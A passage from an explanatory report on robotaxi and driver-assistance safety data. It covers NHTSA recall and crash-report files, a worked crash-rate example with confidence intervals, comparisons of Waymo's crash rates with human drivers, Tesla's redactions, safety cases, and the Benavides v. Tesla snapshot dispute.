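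- **Before.** When Waymo recalled software that might not stop for flooded lanes, it had only an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

A remedy can include more than code changes. A 2024 recall covered vehicles until they had both a new software release and a new map, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*.

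Waymo reported both the towed-pickup and construction-zone recalls within four working days of each decision. But the five-day limit does not cover the time a company takes to decide, and the company holds most of the evidence. NHTSA can seek penalties if a company delays a decision that the facts already required, but the agency must first learn those facts. If a developer quietly fixes a dangerous fault and never classes it as a safety defect, the public may never hear of it.

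### Root causes that outsiders cannot check

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the towed-pickup filing. It left the field blank in the construction-zone filing, both in June and when it amended the report in July.

Descriptions elsewhere in the filings partly explain the cause, but not in enough detail for an outsider to test the explanation. They do not show how many of the seven Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone and how many recognised it but gave priority to something else. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA also published, Waymo promised software that would better avoid and detect construction zones, along with "additional operational protocols". The July version describes the changes more specifically, for example that the car now slows down when it may be in a construction zone,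 but it contains no test results.

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their code, and a full log may show bystanders' faces. Companies could still publish how many past and invented scenes they used to test a fix, how often the old and new software versions failed, and what they assumed about other road users. Without this information, the public mostly has to judge a repair by whether the fault comes back.

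Federal tests of driving behaviour would offer another check. In July 2026 Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said the agency planned to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials hope to finish the requirements before the end of President Trump's term. If the tests include a coned-off freeway lane, an outsider without access to the developer's logs could check whether a new release stays out of it. Developers could tune their software to pass the test, so the cone layout would have to vary.

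## Working out a crash rate from the public reports

Outsiders cannot examine a developer's logs, but they can download its crash reports and try to work out how often its cars crash. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the exposure, the amount of driving over which they happened. NHTSA publishes the reports but does not collect the miles driven. Counting the crashes also takes care, because the rows in NHTSA's files do not correspond one-to-one with crashes.

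### From rows to crashes

NHTSA publishes three spreadsheet files and updates them monthly. One holds ADS crashes, one holds Level 2 crashes, and a third, called "Other", holds crashes where the type of system is unknown. All three start on 16 June 2025. An archive holds the older reports, which have different columns. Each row is one version of one company's report, and turning rows into crashes takes four steps:

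1. Keep only the latest version of each report. An updated report keeps its Report ID and gets a higher Report Version.
2. Merge reports of the same crash, which normally share a Same Incident ID. Since 2025 a second company files only if it has materially different information, so read both reports and keep the more severe outcome.
3. Check which system was on. Because some companies mislabelled their systems, search all three files for the company's name. In the older files, an ADS row that gives the driver as "Consumer" needs a second look, because few cars on sale have an ADS.
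4. Remove events that do not fit the question, such as those on private property or under manual control. Keep the crashes in which a safety driver took over at the last moment, or the count will lose some of the system's worst failures.

The Same Incident ID usually links reports of the same crash, even when different companies filed them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that it had linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors and 139 from Waymo and its contractor Transdev, and had missed only five pairs among 2,668 crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, objected that the ID works by company and not by crash. NHTSA warns that the ID may be wrong or absent when a report lacks a correct VIN, so it is still worth checking for unlinked rows with the same month, city and time of day.

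Jang put both generations of ADS files through similar steps. Keeping one row per report cut 3,773 rows to 3,336, and further filtering and merging left 2,668 crashes. Reading the narratives removed another 218, mostly because the ADS had not been engaged, which left 2,450. Jang probably removed too many reports by treating the 222 marked "Parking Lot" as off the public road. NHTSA's guide to the older files, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, includes on-street parking in that category.

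Skipping steps can distort the results. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, pooled the ADS and Level 2 files and removed duplicates by Report ID alone. When two companies report the same crash, their reports have different Report IDs, so both stay in the data. The researchers also found that air bags fired in most of the crashes, but this partly reflects the reporting criteria, because a fired air bag is one of the main reasons a Level 2 crash gets into the files.

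### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a robotaxi company's cars are in crashes that deploy an air bag in any vehicle. The company's reports of such crashes fill 26 rows in the ADS file.

| Step | Rows removed | Rows left |
|---|---|---|
| All versions of the reports | | 26 |
| Keep the latest version of each report | 3 | 23 |
| Merge a partner company's reports of the same crashes | 2 | 21 |
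| Remove a staff car that was using a Level 2 feature | 1 | 20 |

The analyst finds no further ADS crashes in the other two files. If the company's cars drove 40 million miles in the same period, the rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5 crashes per million miles.

Chance affects a count as small as 20, so the same cars driving the same miles again might have 14 crashes or 27. Analysts usually express this uncertainty with a 95 percent interval from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The lower end is the average crash count at which 20 or more crashes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the average at which 20 or fewer would occur that rarely.

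In a spreadsheet, `CHISQ.INV(0.025, 40)/2` gives the lower end, 12.2 crashes, and `CHISQ.INV(0.975, 42)/2` gives the upper end, 30.9. The 40 in the first formula is twice the count of 20 crashes, and the 42 is twice the count plus two. Dividing both results by 40 million miles gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.77 crashes per million miles. The interval accounts for chance variation in the count, but not for missing crashes or wrong mileage.

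The analyst then needs a human rate for the same outcome. Waymo publishes one for each of its main cities. In Los Angeles, human drivers on surface streets are in 1.23 air bag crashes per million miles, which works out to 49 over 40 million miles. If the company drives there, its 20 crashes are 59 percent fewer than that, with an interval of 37 to 75 percent. In Austin the human rate is 2.32, so the same 20 crashes would be 78 percent fewer.

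### Choosing which crashes to count

Which crashes are counted can change the rate far more than chance does. Suppose the same company reported 300 crashes of all kinds over those 40 million miles.

| What counts as a crash | Crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the company reported | 300 | 7.50 | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| An air bag fired in any vehicle | 20 | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.77 |
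| An air bag fired in the company's vehicle | 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| A serious injury or death | 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

Each of these rates is valid, but comparing one with a human rate that has a different reporting threshold can be very misleading. In a study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 372 crashes that met the study's basic conditions. That is 7.4 per million miles, 83 percent more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. But most of the 372 were scrapes that human drivers would not have reported. The researchers judged that people might have reported 64 of them to the police, which is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers.

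The three researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of them had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises Waymo's crash rate. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 16 percent of the crashes marked "no", 42 percent of the "maybes" and 68 percent of the "yeses". This suggests that the labels are meaningful, although the method is subjective.

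Comparing air bag deployments requires little of this judgement, since the federal form and police records both note whether an air bag fired. Injuries are harder to match. A company marks an injury "Serious" on the federal form if it required hospitalisation or emergency treatment, while the police reserve their comparable category for incapacitating injuries. Waymo therefore requests the police report for each crash it has filed as serious or fatal, and counts the crash only if the police rated it at least as severe. Until the report arrives, Waymo lists the case as "unknown".

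Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity, because fleet operators also tow cars with little damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, the share of crashes involving a reversing vehicle seemed 10.3 times as high for ADS vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of those crashes counted as severe.

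For driverless crashes, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, but Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who keeps only the "None" rows for 2021 to 2024 therefore misses the crashes Cruise entered as "Remote" and gets 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

### Finding the miles

The older federal files have a "Mileage" column, which gives the odometer reading of the car that crashed. Adding up these readings does not give the fleet's total miles driven, because most of the fleet's cars never appear in the file.

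Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). For other companies, an analyst can only guess the mileage. If the company in the example had not published its mileage, the analyst might know from press reports that it ran about 500 cars for 400 days.

| Assumed miles per car per day | Total miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
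|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 million | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.54 |
| 200 | 40 million | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.77 |
| 300 | 60 million | 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.51 |

With the lowest guess, the interval includes the human rate in Los Angeles, so the cars might be no safer than human drivers. With the highest, they look much safer. The crash reports cannot show which guess is right. Teoh and colleagues had the same problem with Cruise: they found 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a rate without suitable mileage.

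The published mileage and the crash count also have to cover the same driving. Waymo publishes only its "rider-only" miles, those without a human driver. If a company did the same and 5 of its 20 crashes happened with a safety driver on board, the analyst would have to drop those 5, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.38.

### Choosing the human drivers

Crash statistics often count crashes, while a fleet's rate counts its vehicles that crashed. The rate of crashed vehicles is higher because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles would match the average driver, but it would look 74 percent worse if compared with the 1.9 figure. For the same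 reason, when two cars from one fleet hit each other, as two pairs of Cruise cars did in 2023, the analyst should count two crashed vehicles.

The human miles should come from the same kinds of road as the automated miles. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways between 2021 and 2024, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway miles from the human figures, along with the 22 percent of human crashes that happened on freeways. Location matters as much as road type. Two studies of Waymo's injury crashes, one by IIHS and one by Waymo, used very different human rates but reached similar totals.

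| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars (Teoh and colleagues) | Human drivers (Teoh and colleagues) | Difference | Waymo cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Waymo) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| All cities studied | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

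Waymo's own figures show a higher rate for its cars than the IIHS study does because Waymo counts every alleged injury, including minor ones that Teoh and colleagues thought nobody would report. The two also cover different periods, with the IIHS study ending in 2024 and Waymo's figures running to June 2026.

Waymo's figure for the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for under-reporting, which raises the human rate by nearly half because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. The remaining difference, a factor of about 3.6, probably comes mostly from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo used the counties it serves and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which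 tend to be dense and to have more crashes.

Waymo's choice better matches where its cars drive, but the result for one city depends heavily on it. The under-reporting correction matters less; without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities.

### Changes in the count that are not changes in driving

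The 2025 amendment cut many minor ADS crashes from the reports, so a falling count may reflect the new criteria. Suppose the example company reported 200 crashes over the 20 million miles before June 2025 and 100 over the next 20 million. Its reported rate would have halved from 10 to 5 crashes per million miles even if its cars drove as before. To compare the two periods, an analyst should count only outcomes that companies had to report throughout, such as an air bag deployment or someone being taken to the hospital.

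Waymo uses a broader outcome, any alleged injury, and states that companies must report all such crashes. That is no longer quite true, because an injury that doesn't require a trip to a hospital does not by itself make a crash reportable. This probably affects few injury crashes, and Waymo may report them anyway, but it could account for a small part of any drop in reported injury crashes after June 2025.

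Level 2 counts have a larger defect because they depend on what data the carmaker receives from its cars. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from every car and learns of 95, while the other relies on customers' complaints and learns of 20. The first carmaker's system would look almost five times as dangerous, though the companies differ only in how they find out about crashes. NHTSA warns readers not to treat the reports as representative of all crashes. The "source" columns show whether a company first learned of each crash from the car's own data, which helps readers roughly judge how much to distrust a comparison.

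The reports also do not assign fault, and usually another vehicle hits the ADS vehicle. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis by NHTSA staff, found that the ADS vehicle was in front in 97 percent of 446 rear-end crashes. The ADS vehicle was stopped in about 60 percent of all crashes with the ADS engaged.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which avoids having to decide whether the struck car contributed, for instance by braking needlessly. Breaking the crashes down by type gives some idea of where the system is weakest. Among the crash types for which Waymo reports a significant reduction in injuries, the reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for crashes at intersections. Rear-end crashes also make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that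 Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40 percent less often, but that estimate is consistent with no difference.

Company narratives are an unreliable guide to fault. Jang had a language model classify each crash from its narrative, with instructions to judge only by which parts of the vehicles touched. The contact areas recorded elsewhere in the reports showed that the ADS vehicle hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of those that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how the companies framed the events.

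### What the studies have found

Waymo has the most miles and the most studies. Its own researchers published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million driverless miles. The first found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, as Jang summarises it, and the second found 85 percent fewer serious injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, its total through June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so quoted figures go out of date quickly.

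| Through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the human rate is right, the confidence interval for a count of three puts the reduction between 85 and 99 percent. The reduction is large at either end, but the estimate would fall from 95 to 90 percent if three cases still listed as "unknown" turned out to be serious crashes.

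Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 271 million miles would have about six fatal crashes on average, and by chance alone might have anywhere from 2 to 11.

The IIHS study supports Waymo's main result with a different method. It found a 68 percent reduction in crashes that people might report to the police, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. Results for single cities are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but Waymo's figure came from two crashes in about half a million miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

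Jang's approach needs no mileage, so it can include every ADS operator. It compared the mix of crash types in ADS crashes with the mix in NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. Two differences held up under every definition Jang tried. The driverless share was 23 to 46 percent of the human share for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 19 to 56 percent for single-vehicle crashes. The result for turning crashes is less secure because it depends on the language model's interpretation of the narratives. Neither result can show whether ADS vehicles crash more or less often, since a company could have an unusual mix of crashes at any crash rate.

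### Objections to Waymo's results

Most critics accept that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they drive now, but question how widely the result applies. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Quartz also said the comparison was with human drivers on identical routes, which overstates the match. Waymo weights human crash rates by area, but it has no data on humans driving the same trips and cannot adjust for the time of day. The lack of a time-of-day adjustment may make Waymo's cars look worse in the comparison, since crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of the Waymo cars' crashes happened in the dark,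 compared with 27 percent for human drivers.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver in a new one. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars overall. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

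Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that IIHS studied had nobody inside. Jang compared how often ADS crashes and crashes of human-driven cars caused an injury, and found that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference. Waymo replies that air bags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in air bag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This supports the overall result well, but calculating an injury rate for occupied cars alone would require their mileage, which Waymo does not publish.

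Independent researchers also depend on Waymo for mileage data. Teoh and colleagues counted the crashes themselves but took the mileage from a Waymo paper. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to erase the difference they found, so a smaller error would change the size of the benefit but not reverse it.

A long-run average can also hide a recent fault. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so a bad release that ran for a few weeks would barely change the average. Faults that cause no collision, such as passing stopped school buses, don't add to the crash count.

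### Can compliance data measure safety?

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people misuse reports like these when they treat them as a test of how safe a system is. NHTSA collects the reports to find defects, and the researchers identify four ways in which a comparison between systems can then go wrong:

- A reported crash is an event, and safety is a broader quality that the event may not represent.
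- A count without miles partly measures how much a fleet drives.
- Companies drive in different places and conditions.
- Companies differ in which events they detect and how they describe them.

The argument is right about raw counts. NHTSA's staff take the same view. Espeland introduced crash statistics from the reports with a note that "no safety claims are being made". The third point applies even when the miles are known. In Waymo's human benchmarks, injury crashes are 3.4 times as common per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Two equally good systems, one in each city, could therefore have very different crash rates. Comparing each system with human drivers in its own city is fairer than comparing the two systems with each other.

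The reports can still be used for evaluation if someone supplies the missing information. Lin and colleagues regard studies that include mileage as stronger evidence, and ask researchers to state their assumptions about exposure, location and reporting before drawing conclusions. The Waymo studies largely do this, and the difference they find from human drivers is large enough to hold under quite different assumptions. These methods could not distinguish a system that was 10 percent safer than human drivers from the drivers themselves, because the choice of benchmark alone can change the result too much.

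Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. That would fix the exposure problem for ADS fleets. Outsiders could work out rates for companies other than Waymo, and check claims such as Avride's that its crashes were falling relative to its miles. They could also detect some faults sooner. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a month at the example's rate of 0.5 air bag crashes per million, and a bad update doubles that rate. In the first month the fleet would typically have 5 crashes instead of 2.5. Without the fault, there would still be about an 11 percent chance of 5 or more. After three months it would typically have 15 crashes instead of 7.5, and the chance of 15 or more without the fault would be about 1 percent.

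Even with mileage data, analysts would still have to sort through the crashes. Teoh and colleagues read every narrative, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They ask NHTSA to mark the best record of each crash, adopt the police scale for injuries, record who was driving just before the impact, and replace vague descriptions of damage with standard codes. Jang's results suggest that software cannot fully make up for poor narratives. The language model marked 20 of 112 air bag crashes as too minor to report to the police because their narratives never mentioned the air bag.

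For Level 2 systems, the crash rate would be unreliable even with complete mileage data. A carmaker that never learns of most crashes would report few crashes over many miles, and its system would look very safe.

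## What companies publish and what they withhold

Outsiders can calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company publishes its mileage, which no federal rule requires. NHTSA publishes companies' crash reports, except for three fields, including the narrative, that a company may claim as confidential. Most other disclosure is voluntary and varies widely.

The table compares five developers using the latest evidence, from May to November 2026. The Tesla column covers the company's robotaxis except where it mentions Level 2.

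| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox | Aurora (trucks) | Avride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash narratives | Published | Published since May 2026; Level 2 narratives withheld | Published | Published | Published |
| Miles driven | By city, every quarter | None that outsiders can match to its crashes | No regular figures | A company total, nearly 440,000 to June 2026 | None |
| Downloadable data | Its own crash and mileage files, plus NHTSA's | NHTSA's files | NHTSA's files | NHTSA's files | NHTSA's files |
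| Safety case or report | Its method and release criteria, not the full case | Crash statistics for its Level 2 system | General safety reports | An outline, not the full case | No full case |
| Software changes | Recall filings | Recall filings, and release notes for car owners | Recall filings | Recall filings, if any | Recall filings |
| Remote assistance | Role described, no regular figures | Role described, no regular figures | No regular figures | No regular figures | No regular figures |

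None of the five companies publishes a full log of changes to its driving software, so outsiders usually learn of a change only from a recall.

The companies also do not regularly publish how often their vehicles ask a person for help, although that figure would show how much of the driving the ADS can manage alone. Most of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from incidents. For example, the NTSB disclosed that a Waymo assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. Tesla also employs teleoperators, who drive its cars remotely. It told regulators that they may do so below 10 mph to reposition a car or get it out of a difficult spot, according to Self Driving Cars 360's *Tesla robotaxis tied to two collisions*.

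### Tesla's robotaxi narratives

Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. No other ADS operator did this, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. That month, Tesla filed new versions of its older reports without the confidentiality claims. The table shows how this changed one report of a January 2026 crash in Austin.

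| Public version | Narrative |
|---|---|
| Before the change | "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION" |
| After the change | "The Tesla vehicle made contact with a temporary barricade for a construction site" |

According to the rest of the new text, which *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) quotes, the safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation. A teleoperator took over while the car was stopped and drove it into the barricade at about 9 mph. In July 2025 another teleoperator had driven a car up a kerb and into a metal fence.

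Without the narratives, an analyst would probably have blamed the software for both crashes. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla first entered a remote operator in the form's driver field in a later report, about a car in Houston that a teleoperator drove into a tree stump at 2 mph.

The 17 reports cover July 2025 to March 2026. In seven of the crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the Tesla hit a fixed object or a parked vehicle or trailer, twice with a teleoperator driving. The other two involved a dog and a reversing car. EV Wire, which reproduces the reports, puts the average speed at 5.9 mph.

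Electrek, a news site that had long criticised the redactions, concluded that secrecy had hurt Tesla because the crash count alone made its record look worse than it was. But the narratives also showed a pattern that the count could not, of cars hitting objects such as a chain, a trailer hitch and a pole. Tesla seems to have kept publishing the narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises one from September 2026, in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

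### Tesla's Level 2 narratives

Tesla has not made the same change for privately owned cars that use Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 systems. The table combines Electrek's account of the ADS reports with the Level 2 figures in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026).

| Reports | Share of narratives withheld |
|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, before May 2026 | All |
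| Tesla robotaxis, the same 17 crashes since May 2026 | None |
| Tesla Level 2, nearly 4,000 crashes | 99.9% |
| GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota, Level 2 | Almost none |
| Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, ADS | None |

At that rate, the public can read about four of Tesla's Level 2 narratives. Tesla also withholds the software version and the operational design domain in almost all of its Level 2 reports. It files about 85 percent of the industry's Level 2 reports, so its practice determines most of what the public can learn about such crashes. Lambert accepts that the high count does not necessarily mean Tesla's system is worse, because its cars probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's.

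Lambert, who edits Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to news stories about fatal crashes. The reports still give the city, month, type of road, vehicle, speed before the crash and time of day. Converting the time from UTC to local time and comparing it with the time police gave is often enough to identify a crash. A match can show that driver assistance was in use in a crash the press covered as an ordinary accident, but not what the system did.

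In two fatal crashes, Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). A car might stop there because the software braked for no reason, the driver braked or the car had already been in a collision. Only the first would point to a software defect. Tesla withheld the reason for the stop in both cases.

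### The reasons for withholding

Tesla has argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public, because competitors could use the data to judge its progress. This is a weak reason to withhold whole narratives, since Tesla's competitors publish theirs and the 17 robotaxi narratives mostly describe what a bystander could have seen. It is a better reason to withhold the software version, because a rival that could sort crashes by version might work out which releases had performed badly.

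Tesla's change of practice in May also makes its Level 2 redactions harder to defend. If an account of a robotaxi hitting a barricade is not a trade secret, an account of a privately owned Tesla hitting one is unlikely to be. Level 2 reports often rely on owners' claims that Tesla disputes, and the company might cite that difference, but disputing a claim does not make it a trade secret.

Brooks (2026), who directs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the order allows broad redactions "without any reasonable assertion of business confidentiality". Companies must support their confidentiality claims, but a redaction stands until NHTSA rules on it. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal inferred that NHTSA could reject Tesla's claims and was choosing not to. They asked the agency to explain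 by 6 July.

#### Misleading comparisons

Companies also have reason to fear that outsiders will misuse their data, for example by comparing raw crash counts. Publishing mileage too does not end the disputes. Walford reports that researchers at Hunter College calculated Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers strongly favors its vehicles, but it rests on about three such crashes, so deciding a few cases differently or choosing a different group of human drivers could completely change the result. Still, the Hunter College researchers could make their case, and others can check it, because the mileage is public.

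The worry about misleading comparisons is also less convincing from a company that publishes its own. Tesla executives have claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving is 10 times safer than a human-driven one. The two senators, relying largely on a Reuters investigation, raised four objections to the statistics behind such claims:

- **Different outcomes.** Tesla counted its own crashes in which an air bag fired and compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. Suppose human drivers have 2 air bag crashes and 4 tow-away crashes per million miles. A fleet with 2 air bag crashes per million miles is exactly average, but on Tesla's method it would look twice as safe.
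- **Different cars.** The comparison group was the average American vehicle, which is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features.
- **A shorter window.** Tesla counts a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on within 5 seconds of it, so its statistics leave out some crashes that fall within NHTSA's 30 seconds.
- **Missing crashes.** Tesla relies on data sent by the car, so it may miss a crash that destroys the transmitter.

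Three of the four objections describe problems that would make Tesla's system look safer than it is, whatever the data. The effect of the fourth could be small or large, depending on how many transmitters fail, which outsiders cannot check.

#### Documents beyond crash reports

Tesla takes a similar approach to other regulatory documents. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which it had certified as meeting every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day to examine the technical data behind that certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its answers contains no information (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026).

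Zoox, by contrast, applied for an exemption for its robotaxi, which has no manual controls. NHTSA has to publish notice of an exemption application and invite comments, so outsiders can see at least part of the company's argument. It doesn't have to do this when a company certifies compliance. The legal route a company chooses therefore affects how much the public learns, regardless of how open the company wants to be.

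### Safety reports and safety cases

In 2017 NHTSA invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments covering twelve topics, including crash data recording and what a vehicle does after a crash. NHTSA does not approve these documents or require companies to write or update them. They show what a company claims its vehicles can do, but they rarely contain enough evidence to test the claims.

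A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this truck can drive this freeway route without unreasonable risk", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. One might be that the truck detects a stopped car in its lane early enough to stop. A truck that travels at 65 mph, needs one second to respond and brakes at 3 m/s² covers 29 metres before braking and 141 metres while braking, so it must detect the car at least 170 metres away. The evidence would be tests showing how often the truck detects cars at that distance at night, in rain and over the top of a hill. A good case also lists the conditions in which the claim fails and explains how the company prevents the truck from driving in them.

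A company's summary might state only that its truck detects stopped vehicles in time. The reader could not tell whether the truck did so in 99 or 99.999 percent of tests, or whether anyone tested it in rain.

Companies have some good reasons to publish only a summary. The full case may contain thousands of documents, change with each software release, and include suppliers' confidential data. Publishing exact detection limits could help competitors, or someone who wanted to make a truck crash. Lawyers may also worry that a frank list of remaining risks would become evidence in a lawsuit. A company could still publish the required distance in the example, the number of tests, and the share that the truck passed.

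By July 2026, after nearly 440,000 autonomous miles, Aurora had closed its internal safety case for driverless trucks on ten commercial routes, meaning that it judged the argument for their safety complete. At the fatal crash rate in the IIHS study of human drivers, a fleet driving that far would have about a 1 percent chance of a fatal crash. A clean record over that distance therefore provides almost no evidence about fatal risk, so the argument for safety has to rest on tests and analysis that outsiders cannot see.

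Brooks objected to relying on safety cases in his comments on a draft federal bill, which would require a company to prepare one but not to submit it unless the government demanded it. He compared this to a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The criticism is fair when nobody outside the company reviews the safety case. Independent reviewers bound by confidentiality could examine it without exposing trade secrets, although the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

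### Benavides v. Tesla

Some data reaches the public only through lawsuits. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, alleging that Autopilot was defective.

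The plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash wanted the "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer compiles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Engineers can turn it into an augmented video showing what the system detected and planned. Tesla said it had no snapshot from this crash. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) and Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

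| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot to Tesla, whose servers confirm receipt. The car marks its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do |
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data is corrupted |
| From May 2023 | The plaintiffs request the data. Tesla finds camera video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot |
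| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court it has no more vehicle log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | The plaintiffs' experts recover the whole snapshot, and proof that Tesla received it |

Tesla said it had searched its servers using the ID numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip. Neither search found anything, so it concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. NHTSA later asked Tesla about the same kind of failure in its audit of late crash reports.

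The plaintiffs recovered the data with the help of a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla had suggested powering on the computer to see what it held, but he objected because that could trigger a software update and overwrite the deleted files. He worked from a forensic copy of the memory instead and found the key data within minutes.

#### What the data showed

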